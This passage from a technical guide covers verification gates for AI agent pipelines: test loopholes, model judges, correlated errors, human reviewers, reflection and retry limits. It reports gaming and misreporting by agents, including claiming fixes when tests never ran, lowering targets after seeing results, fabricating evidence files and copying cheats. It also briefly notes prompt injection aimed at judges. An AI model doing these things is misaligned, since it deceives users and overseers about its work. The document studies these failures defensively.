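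Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before step 2 and checked for a new one straight after it. The Qwen patch failed this test, while the official fix and a patch by another small model, Devstral, passed. The Qwen patch also caused an error when writing to output objects that have no flush function, which had worked before.

The official test had another loophole. It still passed when Gao kept the correct fix but removed step 2. Python automatically flushes an output object when the program no longer needs it, and that flush was enough to satisfy step 4.

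The same thing could happen with the classifier's metrics file. If run 40 left a metrics file in the working folder and run 41 fails to write a new one, the training script may attach the old file to run 41. A check that the file exists and its numbers are in range would not catch this. Emptying the folder before each run prevents it, just as clearing the record of flushes did for Django.

In other cases the tests never ran. One agent's edit to Django broke a function that the test program needed to start. Both requested test suites ended without a pass or fail result, yet the agent claimed to have fixed the issue. A gate should treat a missing result as a failure to verify. A program that starts and exits without an error may not have run any tests, so the log should also record that the intended test began.

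Gao studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, chosen because they could show such mechanisms, so the study doesn't estimate how common the mechanisms are. A project's wider test suite already caught several of the faults. The easiest precaution is therefore to run the whole suite, and to write a more specific test when the user has asked for one particular behaviour. That test should fail on the original code and also if somebody removes the call to the function under test.

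### Matching each claim to its evidence

*ScientistOne* distinguishes four types of claims in a report that a program or model can reasonably check: citations, numbers, methods and conclusions. Each type needs its own kind of evidence, so a finished MLflow run alone is not enough to verify any of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Comparison to make | Mismatch to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The entry in a scholarly database and the text of the work | Does the work exist, and does it support the sentence? | A real identifier attached to an invented description |
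| Number | The raw result from the current version, preferably measured by the harness | Does the reported value match, with the same unit and the same data? | A real figure from another run |
| Method | The code and settings that produced the result | Does the description match what ran? | A part that replaced the original model, described as an addition to it |
| Conclusion | The supporting numbers and the comparisons that the wording implies | Does the conclusion follow, and is it no broader than the tests? | A gain credited to one component that nobody tested separately |

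The examples for methods and conclusions come from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, which also separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that nobody can verify. The distinction matters because the second group can be much larger. The paper's audit checked whether the code that AI research systems ran matched the methods they described. Of 114 such claims by three systems, the evidence contradicted 2, and the auditors couldn't verify 86. Of 122 claims by the paper's own system, which keeps records linking designs to code, the evidence contradicted 1, and the auditors couldn't verify 7. The developers of that system ran the audit themselves, with a fixed budget for checking, so a longer search might have settled some of the unverified claims.

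A correct verdict can also come with an incorrect explanation. In one of Gao's experiments, two models read records of code checks and reported what the records established. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated a fact and 11 others claimed more than the records supported. A gate that checks only the verdict would pass all of these responses.

A builder can combine these precautions in the following procedure:

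1. Split the draft report into separate claims and assign each to a row of the table. One sentence may contain several claims.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, and note who produced it. If the executor could have chosen the value, measure it again or get it from another source.
3. Confirm that the evidence isn't empty and that it belongs to the current code and data.
4. Compare the evidence with the exact wording of the claim. For a test result, also confirm that the intended operation caused it.
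5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Correct a contradicted claim, and remove an unverifiable one or say openly that it is untested.

Suppose the executor's draft on the classifier reads: "An earlier study reached 81% on these photographs. We trained our classifier on mirrored copies as well as the originals, which raised its accuracy to 76.2%." The database entry shows that the study exists, but its text describes a different set of photographs, so the comparison must be removed. The training code creates mirrored copies, and the harness measured 76.2% on the 2,000 held-out photographs. But nobody trained a classifier without the mirrored copies, so there is no evidence that they raised the accuracy. The user should receive this version instead: "We trained the classifier on original and mirrored photographs. Its accuracy was 76.2% on 2,000 held-out photographs.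 We did not test whether the mirrored copies helped."

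## Who should check: a program, a model or a person

The report on the image classifier needed several kinds of checking. A program can compare the 76.2% with the log. A model or a person is better suited to noticing that "raised its accuracy" implies a comparison nobody ran, because that takes some grasp of language. Only the user can decide whether 76.2% is good enough for the purpose.

| Checker | What it judges well | Cost of one check | Typical errors |
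|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Anything that somebody can reduce to a rule, such as a value's range or a test's outcome | Almost nothing, once somebody has written it | Passes every fault the rule doesn't cover, and rejects sound work that breaks a badly written rule |
| Model judge | Meaning, such as whether a passage supports a sentence | One or more model calls | Approves plausible but defective work, and often shares the executor's mistakes |
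| Person | Purpose, acceptable risk, and faults that nobody anticipated | Minutes or hours of somebody's time | Approves without looking closely, especially when the work looks polished |

### What a program can judge

Programs can check more than this division suggests. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a catalogue of 69 agent tasks in fields such as law, finance and medicine, in which every check is a program. They wrote rules for several requirements that sound like matters of opinion.

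| Requirement | What the program tests |
|---|---|
| The objective is measurable | It has a numeric target, a unit and a deadline written as a date |
| The prose is readable | Sentences average 25 words or fewer |
| The runbook, a guide to operating a system, is complete | All seven required headings have text beneath them |
| The privacy policy is complete | All six required disclosure phrases appear |

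These rules only stand in for the requirements. A text can have short sentences and still make no sense. An earlier version of the runbook check passed a document with all seven headings and nothing under any of them. Another check searched data-processing terms for required wording and accepted it even when it appeared in a denial. Programs also reject valid text. A check on software dependencies refused spacing that the official specification allows.

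A program has the advantage that other people can read its rule and correct it once for every later run. A model judge evaluates each attempt afresh, and nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will judge the next one.

### VReAct's comparison of programs and judges

Afoud and Wu tried to measure what programmed checks and model judges each contribute in a pilot study of VReAct. They gave an agent five questions that each needed four linked lookups. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, about four of them relevant, and the agent could search them or read one in full. The same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, filled every role.

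Seven programmed checks tested, for example, whether there was an answer, whether it was of the right type (a person for a "who" question), and whether it was actually an error message from a tool. In one configuration, a model judge then decided whether the evidence supported the answer. All five configurations used the same executor, tools and scoring.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer |
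|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ReAct agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Programmed checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Programmed checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Programmed checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The unchecked agents never finished. Half of their runs had a 12-step limit and reached it. In the other half, which had no limit, the agents kept calling the same tool until the company hosting the model cut them off. The checked agent without a planner answered most questions and stopped with a stated reason on the rest. It averaged 11.8 model calls per run, compared with 12.0 for the plain agent.

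Programmed checks also produced most of the corrections. They rejected 24 answers, and in 8 of those cases the agent then gave a different answer that passed. The judges rejected 3 answers, which led to 1 correction. A corrected answer may still be wrong, because a correction here is any changed answer that the checks accept. The judge's one success was catching an executor that had submitted a literal placeholder as its answer, after all seven programmed checks had accepted it. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line check for this.

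The checks may not account for the whole difference between 8 correct answers and none, because the checked agents also had three loop controls that the unchecked agents lacked. The harness returned the saved result with a warning if the agent repeated an action, ended the run after several unreadable outputs, and shortened long tool results. The unchecked agents failed by repeating themselves, so the warning alone might have prevented these failures. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the checks and the loop controls separately.

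The sample is also smaller than 47 runs suggests. The researchers had turned off randomness in the model's output, and the checked agent's second pass through the questions repeated its first exactly. Its 8 correct answers out of 10 therefore amount to 4 out of 5, and it couldn't answer the question about the navigator's son. Four questions that all favour one agent are too few to rule out chance (two-sided sign test, *p* = 0.125). Afoud and Wu say that the agent with a planner also repeated itself exactly, but two identical passes can't produce 1 correct answer in 10, so the records or the description probably contain an error.

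The pilot's most important limitation for the question of hallucinated claims is that every failure was a missing answer rather than a wrong one, so the checks had no false claims to stop. The pilot is evidence about whether a weak agent can finish or give up sensibly.

Larger models seem to need a different mix of checkers. In the informal runs where larger models gave fluent but wrong answers, the judge rejected some that every programmed check missed, for instance because the evidence was about someone else. Afoud and Wu conclude that every agent should have programmed checks, and that a judge is worth adding where well-written but unsupported answers are likely.

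### Why a model is a poor judge of its own work

Some early agent designs asked a model to criticise its own answer and revise it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues (not the team behind Proof-or-Stop) reported that this approach fails without outside feedback. Afoud and Wu cite the paper as evidence that self-checking of this kind lowers accuracy. The models it tested are now several generations old, but the single model in Isotopes AI's 2026 invoice test also abandoned correct answers when asked to verify them.

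A fresh conversation keeps the executor's justifications out of the judge's context, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or what it tends to overlook. If a model misreads an ambiguous sentence while executing a task, it is likely to misread it again when judging the result.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured a version of this problem across many models. (The first author is Elliot Kim, not the Yubin Kim of TeamBench.) They took the most accurate model from each company, used its answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key, and marked other models against that key. The results differed from the true scores in three ways:

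- Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.
- Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong itself.
- Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company.

Researchers call a judge's bias towards its own output self-preference. Here the effect appeared without favouritism, since the judge only answered the questions and never saw who had written the other answers. Hiding the author's name from a judge therefore won't remove this source of bias. The judge's task in this experiment was harder than at a typical gate, though, because a judge that can read the evidence doesn't have to rely on its own answer.

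Afoud and Wu suggest that one way to make a judge more useful is to use a stronger model for it than for the executor. This would be fairly cheap, since a judge makes one or two calls per subtask and an executor makes 7 to 13. But a builder who already uses the strongest available model as the executor can't do this.

They also suggest asking the judge only questions for which a program supplies the evidence, such as whether a particular passage supports the answer. This keeps the judge from relying on memory, but the judge will miss any fault that the program gave it no evidence about.

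### Different models with the same mistakes

The obvious remedy is to have another company's model do the checking. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey in which UK business leaders said they already do something similar, using one AI system to check another. In the same survey, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

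Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because different programmers can find the same parts of a problem difficult. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of engineers' hope that such programs would fail independently. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

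Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random errors.

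Choosing a checking model from a different company helps less than one might expect. On the smaller leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for accuracy. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

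Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. Their three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider group of strong judges, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models, so using judges from different companies made almost no difference.

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's errors more independent. The correlation between a strong judge's errors and a small open model's errors was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six strong ones raised the number of independent judges they were worth from 1.9 to 3.8. But a judge that makes unusual mistakes must also be accurate enough to be useful, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better by themselves,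 at 93.3%.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. Their errors were correlated, and language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not determine why. One possible reason is that the human raters disagreed with each other, so some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the answer key.

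A small calculation shows how much this matters at a gate. Suppose 1,000 pieces of defective work arrive and each of two judges passes 20% of them. The first judge passes 200. If the second judge's errors are independent, it passes 20% of those 200, so 40 pieces get through both judges:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose the judges tend to overlook the same faults, and the second judge passes 70% of what the first one missed. Then 140 pieces get through:

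0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14%

The second judge still passes only 20% of all defective work, so testing it separately would not reveal the problem. The builder has to test it on the defects the first judge missed. The pessimistic case is also realistic, because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 between the judges' errors, only slightly above the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading models.

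### Requiring both a program and a judge to pass

A builder who adds a model judge to a programmed check can require work to pass both or accept work that passes either. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, in a single attempt, requiring both can't let through more defective work than the programmed check alone, however bad the judge is.

Take a fixed set of defective results and a fixed set of sound ones. The false-accept rate α is the share of the defective set that a gate passes, and the false-reject rate β is the share of the sound set that it rejects. The proof has two steps:

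1. If the combined gate passes a defective result, the program must have passed it too. The combined gate's false accepts are therefore a subset of the program's. Both rates divide by the same number of defective results, so α(both) ≤ α(program).
2. If the program rejects a sound result, the combined gate also rejects it. The combined gate's false rejects therefore include all of the program's, so β(both) ≥ β(program).

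The same reasoning applies with the judge in place of the program, so the combined gate is at least as strict as either check alone, for both sound and defective work.

If a pass from either the program or the judge is enough, the combined gate passes everything the program passes, plus anything else the judge passes. The inequalities therefore reverse to α(either) ≥ α(program) and β(either) ≤ β(program).

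Suppose the program passes 10% of defective work and rejects 2% of sound work, while the judge passes 50% of defective work, about the same share as TeamBench's verifiers did, and rejects 6% of sound work.

| Gate | Defective work passed | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 10% | 2% |
| Judge alone | 50% | 6% |
| Both must pass | 0–10% | 6–8% |
| Either is enough | 50–60% | 0–2% |

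The figure within each range depends on how much the two checkers' errors overlap. If the judge passes every defect the program misses, adding the judge catches no more defects and still blocks more of the sound work.

The rule also limits the damage from prompt injection, which here means text hidden in the work that instructs a model to approve it. Such text may make the judge approve, but it has no effect on the program. Injected text could still make the judge reject sound work and hold up the pipeline. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software always requires both approvals, so nobody can weaken the gate by changing a setting.

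The proof assumes that adding the judge changes neither the programmed check nor the work. The guarantee no longer holds if a builder relaxes the programmed check because the judge backs it up, or lets the judge edit the work. It also applies to each attempt separately, and a stricter gate causes more retries, each of which gives defective work another chance to pass.

### People who approve too quickly

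A person can notice a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, but only by examining the work. TeamBench includes a small study of how people behave in these roles. Eighteen people completed 40 sessions with the same permissions and programmed graders as the agents. Some worked alone, some with two agents, and others in teams of three people.

| | One person | One person with two agents | Three people |
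|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median duration | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |

Most of the mixed sessions amounted to a quick approval. The verifier declared a pass in 16 of the 17 sessions, but the graders gave the work an average partial score of 79%. TeamBench interprets this as people accepting too much, as the model verifiers did.

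The evidence for this is only suggestive. An average partial score of 79% doesn't show how many of the approved results were defective. A mixed session would also be expected to be shorter, because the agents do much of the work. Participants chose their own tasks and roles, so the three groups may have faced different problems.

The human teams filled in 32 surveys afterwards. Seventeen named time pressure as a main cause of failure, 14 named information missing between roles, and only 4 named missed verification. The last figure is weak evidence that verification failures were rare, since people who overlook a fault usually don't know it.

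Polished work may make the problem worse. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) tested a workflow at a large software company in which an agent drafts documents about a system's design and a person must approve each one. Of the 13 practitioners interviewed, 11 rejected using agent output that no human had reviewed. One warned that reviewers may skip the review because the drafts look so good. This was one person's opinion, but it fits the quick approvals in TeamBench.

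Klatt and colleagues recommend concentrating human review on the parts where the agent had to infer something that its source files didn't contain. Their workflow makes this easier by having the agent mark gaps in a draft instead of filling them with plausible text. For the classifier, a person could skip the accuracy figure, which a program has already checked, and focus on whether the test photographs resemble the ones the user cares about.

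### A rule that decides when a person must check

If a model decides which cases need human approval, it can leave the person with nothing to check by never asking. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti tested this at the University of Salento with a contact-centre company (*Governed Agentic Process Automation*, 2026). The task was to set up accounts for new employees. The company supplied 166 invented but realistic profiles, and its policy required human approval for the 43 that combined broad access to data with a managerial role or a contractor's position.

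For each profile, a model chose one of three routes, in increasing order of caution: standard, enhanced, or human approval. The prompt did not include the company's policy. Qwen2.5, with 7.6 billion parameters, chose "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive profiles, so it had apparently detected some risk. Its recall, the share of sensitive profiles it sent for human approval, was 0, but its overall accuracy was still 74% because most profiles didn't need approval.

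The researchers then added a floor, a programmed rule that determines the least cautious route the policy allows. The system uses the model's choice or the floor, whichever is more cautious. Recall rose from 0 to 1.0, and no profile went to a person unnecessarily.

Pacella and colleagues point out that the perfect recall was guaranteed, because the floor and the correct answers both came from the same policy. A program that applied the policy without a model also got all 166 right. The study is therefore weak evidence for combining a model with a rule, but it illustrates the danger of leaving a known rule to a model's discretion. A model that had the policy in its prompt might have done better than Qwen2.5, though without any guarantee.

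The floor is an example of the rule for combining checkers. A profile avoids human approval only if both the policy and the model allow it, so adding the floor can't cause a missed approval or remove an unnecessary one. Without the floor, Llama 3.1, the second model in the study, found all 43 sensitive cases but also sent 10 others to a person. With the floor, it still sent 8 unnecessarily. The drop must come from variation between runs, because a floor can only make a route more cautious.

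### When the law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require two human checkers for systems that carry out remote biometric identification, such as those that recognise people by their faces. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

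This rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for this group of systems start to apply on 2 December 2027.

Very few agent pipelines identify people by their faces, so most builders have no duty under Article 14(5). The rule is still a useful example because it requires two people to verify a result separately, not just sign off on it. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph can make the same mistake, just as two models can, and the second person is more likely to agree after seeing the first one's verdict. A pipeline that needs two approvals should hide each verdict until both people have decided.

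### Choosing a checker

A builder can choose a checker for each requirement in the contract and each claim in the report as follows:

1. **Try a program first.** If code can settle the matter from evidence that the executor doesn't control, use a program. For the classifier, this covers the accuracy figure, the number of photographs, and any overlap between the test and training sets.
2. **Divide requirements that depend on meaning.** Turn whatever part you can into a rule, give the rest to a model judge, and require both to pass. A program can confirm that the training code creates mirrored photographs, and a judge can decide whether the report describes that step fairly.
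3. **Test the judge on what the program misses.** Defects that the program already catches say little about what the judge will add. Use a different model from the executor's, preferably a stronger one.
4. **Add a second judge only if it catches much of what the first one misses.** A model from another company may make the same mistakes, so measure the overlap on known defects before paying for it.
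5. **Keep people for purpose, policy and costly mistakes.** If a policy or law requires human approval, have a program select those cases. Give each reviewer a specific question with the evidence beside it, and occasionally include a known defect to find out whether reviewers are still looking.
6. **Turn repeated discoveries into programs.** When a judge or a person keeps finding the same fault, write a check for it, as Afoud and Wu did with the placeholder answer. The judge and the reviewers can then spend their time on faults that nobody has yet managed to describe in code.

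## Reflecting on a failure and deciding whether to retry

Rejecting defective work keeps it out of the report but leaves the task unfinished. Reflection diagnoses why the attempt failed, proposes a repair, and recommends retrying, escalating the task to a person, or giving up.

If the log shows that the image classifier's training stopped because the graphics processor ran out of memory, it makes sense to retry with a fix, such as processing fewer photographs at a time. If the executor doesn't have permission to read the photographs, retrying won't help until a person grants access.

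### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the three-model design that most later work builds on. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and its score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The Actor then starts again with the latest notes, usually one to three, in its context.

In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt it saw the lamp on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The agent recorded the lamp's location in a note, and its second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds, agents with reflection completed 130 of 134 household tasks, while agents that retried without reflection stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

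Shinn and colleagues also separated reflection from testing on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its code was already correct, and it edited working programs and damaged them. Each gap is only four problems, so the table is weak evidence at best.

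Reflexion stops retrying once a program passes tests that the agent wrote itself, so it never reflects on a wrong program that passes. This hurt it on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, where 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored without it. On HumanEval, where only 1.4% of passing programs were wrong, Reflexion raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%.

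In the question-answering experiments, the Evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and agents retried only the questions they got wrong. A pipeline in real use has no answer key, so reflection would probably improve its results less than it did in the experiments.

### Reflection with and without outside feedback

Later work mostly supports the view that reflection needs new information. Besides the 2023 finding that models fail to correct their own reasoning unaided, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that, on objective tasks, asking a model to revise an answer without outside feedback had much the same effect as asking it to answer again. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught those errors when someone else presented them.

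Outside feedback helps, but agents can misread it. In *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026), agents saw error messages and the results of running their code before judging their answers, but they still flagged correct answers as wrong, at rates above 44% when a task took several turns. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) found that reflection substantially changed how agents worked but improved their output only modestly within a fixed retry budget.

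*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when checking and repairing a step does more good than harm:

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

Here *p* is the chance that the step is initially correct, *c* the chance of flagging an error, and *r* the chance of then fixing it. The chance of flagging a correct step is *f*, and the chance that the needless repair breaks it is *b*.

Suppose reflection flags 60% of errors and fixes half of those, but also flags 10% of correct steps and breaks 30% of those. An executor that is right 80% of the time improves to 83.6%. One that is right 95% of the time drops to about 93.7%, because it has fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to break. A builder who upgrades the executor should therefore retest the reflection step.

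### Why reflection should not accept work

The reflection step should send its advice to the executor, and the new attempt should pass through the same gate as the old one. If reflection could accept the result of its own patch, it would be checking its own work, as would a verifier with permission to edit code. With this separation, a bad suggestion usually wastes one attempt rather than putting a false claim in the report.

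EviBound's reflection service applies a patch only if its confidence in the patch is about 0.7 or higher. Chen suggests adjusting this threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 according to the risk. The threshold only reduces the number of attempts, since the gate still checks the result.

When reflection correctly concludes that the gate is at fault, it should send the dispute to whoever maintains the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a defective result from a broken check by who owns the file that caused the problem. If the executor wrote a file that the gate can't parse, the gate should reject the work and return the error message so that the executor can fix it. If the unreadable file is the gate's own reference data, which the executor may not change, the run should stop, even though the error message may be identical.

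Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers treated an empty or malformed file from the executor as a broken check, so the run ended even though the executor could have repaired the file.

A check may also fail to run, for example because a test server is down. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the result as indeterminate and repeating the check on the same work. Sending the work back would make the executor look for a fault that may not exist.

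### EviBound's routes after a rejection

When EviBound's verification gate rejects a result, the system sends the task back to the phase that should be able to fix the result with the least repeated work.

| Reason for rejection | Where the task goes | What the agents do there |
|---|---|---|
| The run or a required file is missing from MLflow | Phase 6.5, evidence regeneration | Log the files again, recreate the run identifier or fix the logging code |
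| The run did not finish | Phase 5.5, runtime repair | Read the logs, patch the code and run it again |
| A metric is out of range | Phase 4.5, contract refinement | Revise the criteria |
| The task's scope is wrong | Phase 3, re-planning | Revise the task and propose a new implementation |

Each of the three retry phases (4.5, 5.5 and 6.5) allows at most two retries. A task leaves the loop when it passes, when it runs out of retries, or when something critical fails, such as MLflow. A person reviews any task that runs out of retries.

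The routes save time because a missing list of photographs, for example, doesn't require retraining the classifier. But they leave a gap for metrics that are missing from the log. The routing rules cover only metrics that are out of range, and a separate list of triggers sends any "metric mismatch" to evidence regeneration instead. If an accuracy figure is missing, the harness should measure the saved model. Changing the criteria or accepting a number from the executor would not be an adequate fix.

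Evidence regeneration and contract refinement also give the executor the benefit of the doubt, so a pipeline that always responds to failure in these ways can pass work that actually failed.

### Changing the criteria after seeing the result

After seeing an accuracy of 76.2%, agents can use contract refinement to lower a required minimum of 90% until the model passes. Some corrections to the contract are legitimate, though. If it specifies accuracy as a decimal from 0 to 1 and the training code logs 76.2, the gate will reject the value because the units differ. Fixing the unit doesn't change what counts as success, and the agents would make the same correction whatever the accuracy was. Lowering the minimum isn't legitimate, because nobody would have proposed it if the model had reached 91%.

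Any changed contract should pass through the approval gate again as a new version. Approval by the same three agents offers little protection, since they have just seen the result and may favor changes that let the task finish. If a change affects what counts as success, the user should decide, and the report should give both versions: "Accuracy was 76.2%. The original target was 90%."

### Recreating evidence for work that did not happen

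A file may be missing because the executor forgot to attach it or because the executor never did the work. In either case, an agent told "list of test photographs missing" can pass the gate by writing a list of 2,000 file names. Recreating the run identifier is even riskier, because a new MLflow record may have no link to the training that supposedly produced the results.

The harness can prevent this by fingerprinting every output file when execution ends. When the agents regenerate evidence, they may attach only files whose fingerprints match. If no matching file exists, the executor has to repeat the work under a new identifier, and the old run stays in the record as a failure.

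The record should include every attempt, with the versions of the work, the contract and the check. If a pipeline reruns an unreliable check until the work passes and records only the pass, it selects work that passed by luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the same practice against a reliable check "score-shopping". For the classifier, an accuracy of 91% means less if it was the best of 20 training runs scored on the same test photographs, and a record of one run wouldn't show the user that.

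The harness should keep this record for auditors but give the next attempt only the reason for the last rejection, since agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats even when those cheats had been rejected.

### How retries raise the chance of a false accept

A retry gives the executor another chance to succeed and the gate another chance to make a mistake. Take a task on which every attempt is defective, and let α be the chance that the gate passes any one of them. The gate rejects one attempt with probability 1 − α. If its verdicts are independent, it rejects all *k* attempts with probability (1 − α)^*k*. The chance that at least one defective attempt passes is therefore:

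1 − (1 − α)^*k*

| Attempts | α = 1.8% | α = 23.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 93.0% |

Both values of α come from Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests of their own gates, using different sets of planted defects.

If attempts are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. A programmed check gives the same verdict each time it receives the same defective file, so after three submissions the chance of a false accept is still α. More generally, if a gate always misses some defects and always catches others, retries that repeat the same defect add less risk than the formula predicts.

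The risk is higher than the formula predicts if the executor learns to satisfy the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider this likely, because each rejection gives the executor information about what the gate checks, but they have not measured it. If α rose from 23.3% to 40% and then 60% over three attempts, the chance of a false accept would be 82% instead of 55%. Good reflection could contribute to such a rise because it explains the rejection. The advice should describe the fault in the work, and some of the gate's tests should stay hidden from the executor.

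Builders should also measure α on the executor's own mistakes. Han points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the kind a particular model tends to make.

### What false rejects add

In practice, some attempts are sound. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are sound and β the share of sound work that the gate rejects. The gate then accepts an attempt with probability:

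*s* = *p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if the executor retries until something passes, and the attempts are independent, it needs 1/*s* attempts on average. The accepted result is wrong with probability (1 − *p*)α/*s*. With α at 23.3%, this gives:

| Attempts that are sound | Sound work rejected | Average attempts | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
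| 90% | 0% | 1.1 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6 | 18.9% |
| 50% | 30% | 2.1 | 25.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 3.2 | 67.7% |

When the gate wrongly rejects 30% of sound work, the executor makes more attempts, which takes time, and a larger share of the work that finally passes is defective.

False rejects tend to recur on the same task. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that language models had written for agent tasks. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejects came from programs that rejected every result for their task. Retrying can't get past such a gate. If a task has failed several times for the same reason, it is worth running a known good result through the gate before trying again.

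### The limits of resampling

The last row of the table above explains much of what Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in their experiments for *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write programs until one passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. More attempts can't make an accepted program more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling even with unlimited computing.

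The share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks passed within a few tries, which left the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even when computing was free. If wrong programs did enough harm, it was best not to try at all.

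These were 2024 models writing short programs, and each attempt started from scratch. Reflection with good outside evidence can make the next attempt more likely to be correct, which fresh sampling can't do, so the best retry budget may be larger in a pipeline that includes such reflection. But reflection doesn't remove the faults that the gate misses. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same problem in mathematics, where some solutions that passed automatic grading still failed a manual check, however many samples the model produced.

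Asking a model judge to vote several times on each attempt does not reliably make the accepted answers more accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates two examples in which 40% of attempts are correct. In one, replacing a single verdict with the majority of very many verdicts raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 46.0% to 52.6%. In the other, the share falls from 56.1% to 50.0%, because the judge accepts some wrong answers more often than not and a majority vote then accepts them every time.

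### A limit on the total number of attempts

A retry budget for each task does not by itself limit retries across the whole pipeline. When a task fails because of an earlier one, the pipeline may reopen the earlier task and everything that depends on it, restoring their retry budgets so that they can run again.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the pipeline still stops if one global budget *R* limits the number of such repairs. If task *v* may make *m*ᵥ attempts per round, then:

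total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

Each task *v* can be attempted at most *m*ᵥ times per round. A repair starts a new round and resets these counts, but the pipeline allows only *R* repairs in total. It can therefore run at most *R* + 1 rounds, each with at most Σ*m*ᵥ attempts. For example, a pipeline of five tasks with three attempts each and *R* = 2 makes at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. The actual number is usually lower because a repair reopens only some of the tasks, but a builder can calculate the limit before running the pipeline.

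Separate repair budgets don't give this guarantee if a repair also restores them. For example, if data preparation and training may each reopen the other once, and reopening a task restores its full budget, the two can keep reopening each other indefinitely.

| Event | Repairs left for preparation | Repairs left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Training fails and reopens preparation | 1 | 0 |
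| Preparation fails and reopens training | 0 | 1 |
| Training fails and reopens preparation | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the same as the second, so the two tasks can reopen each other forever without either exceeding its budget. EviBound could have this problem because Chen limits retries within each phase but not re-planning, and doesn't specify whether a re-planned task gets its retries back.

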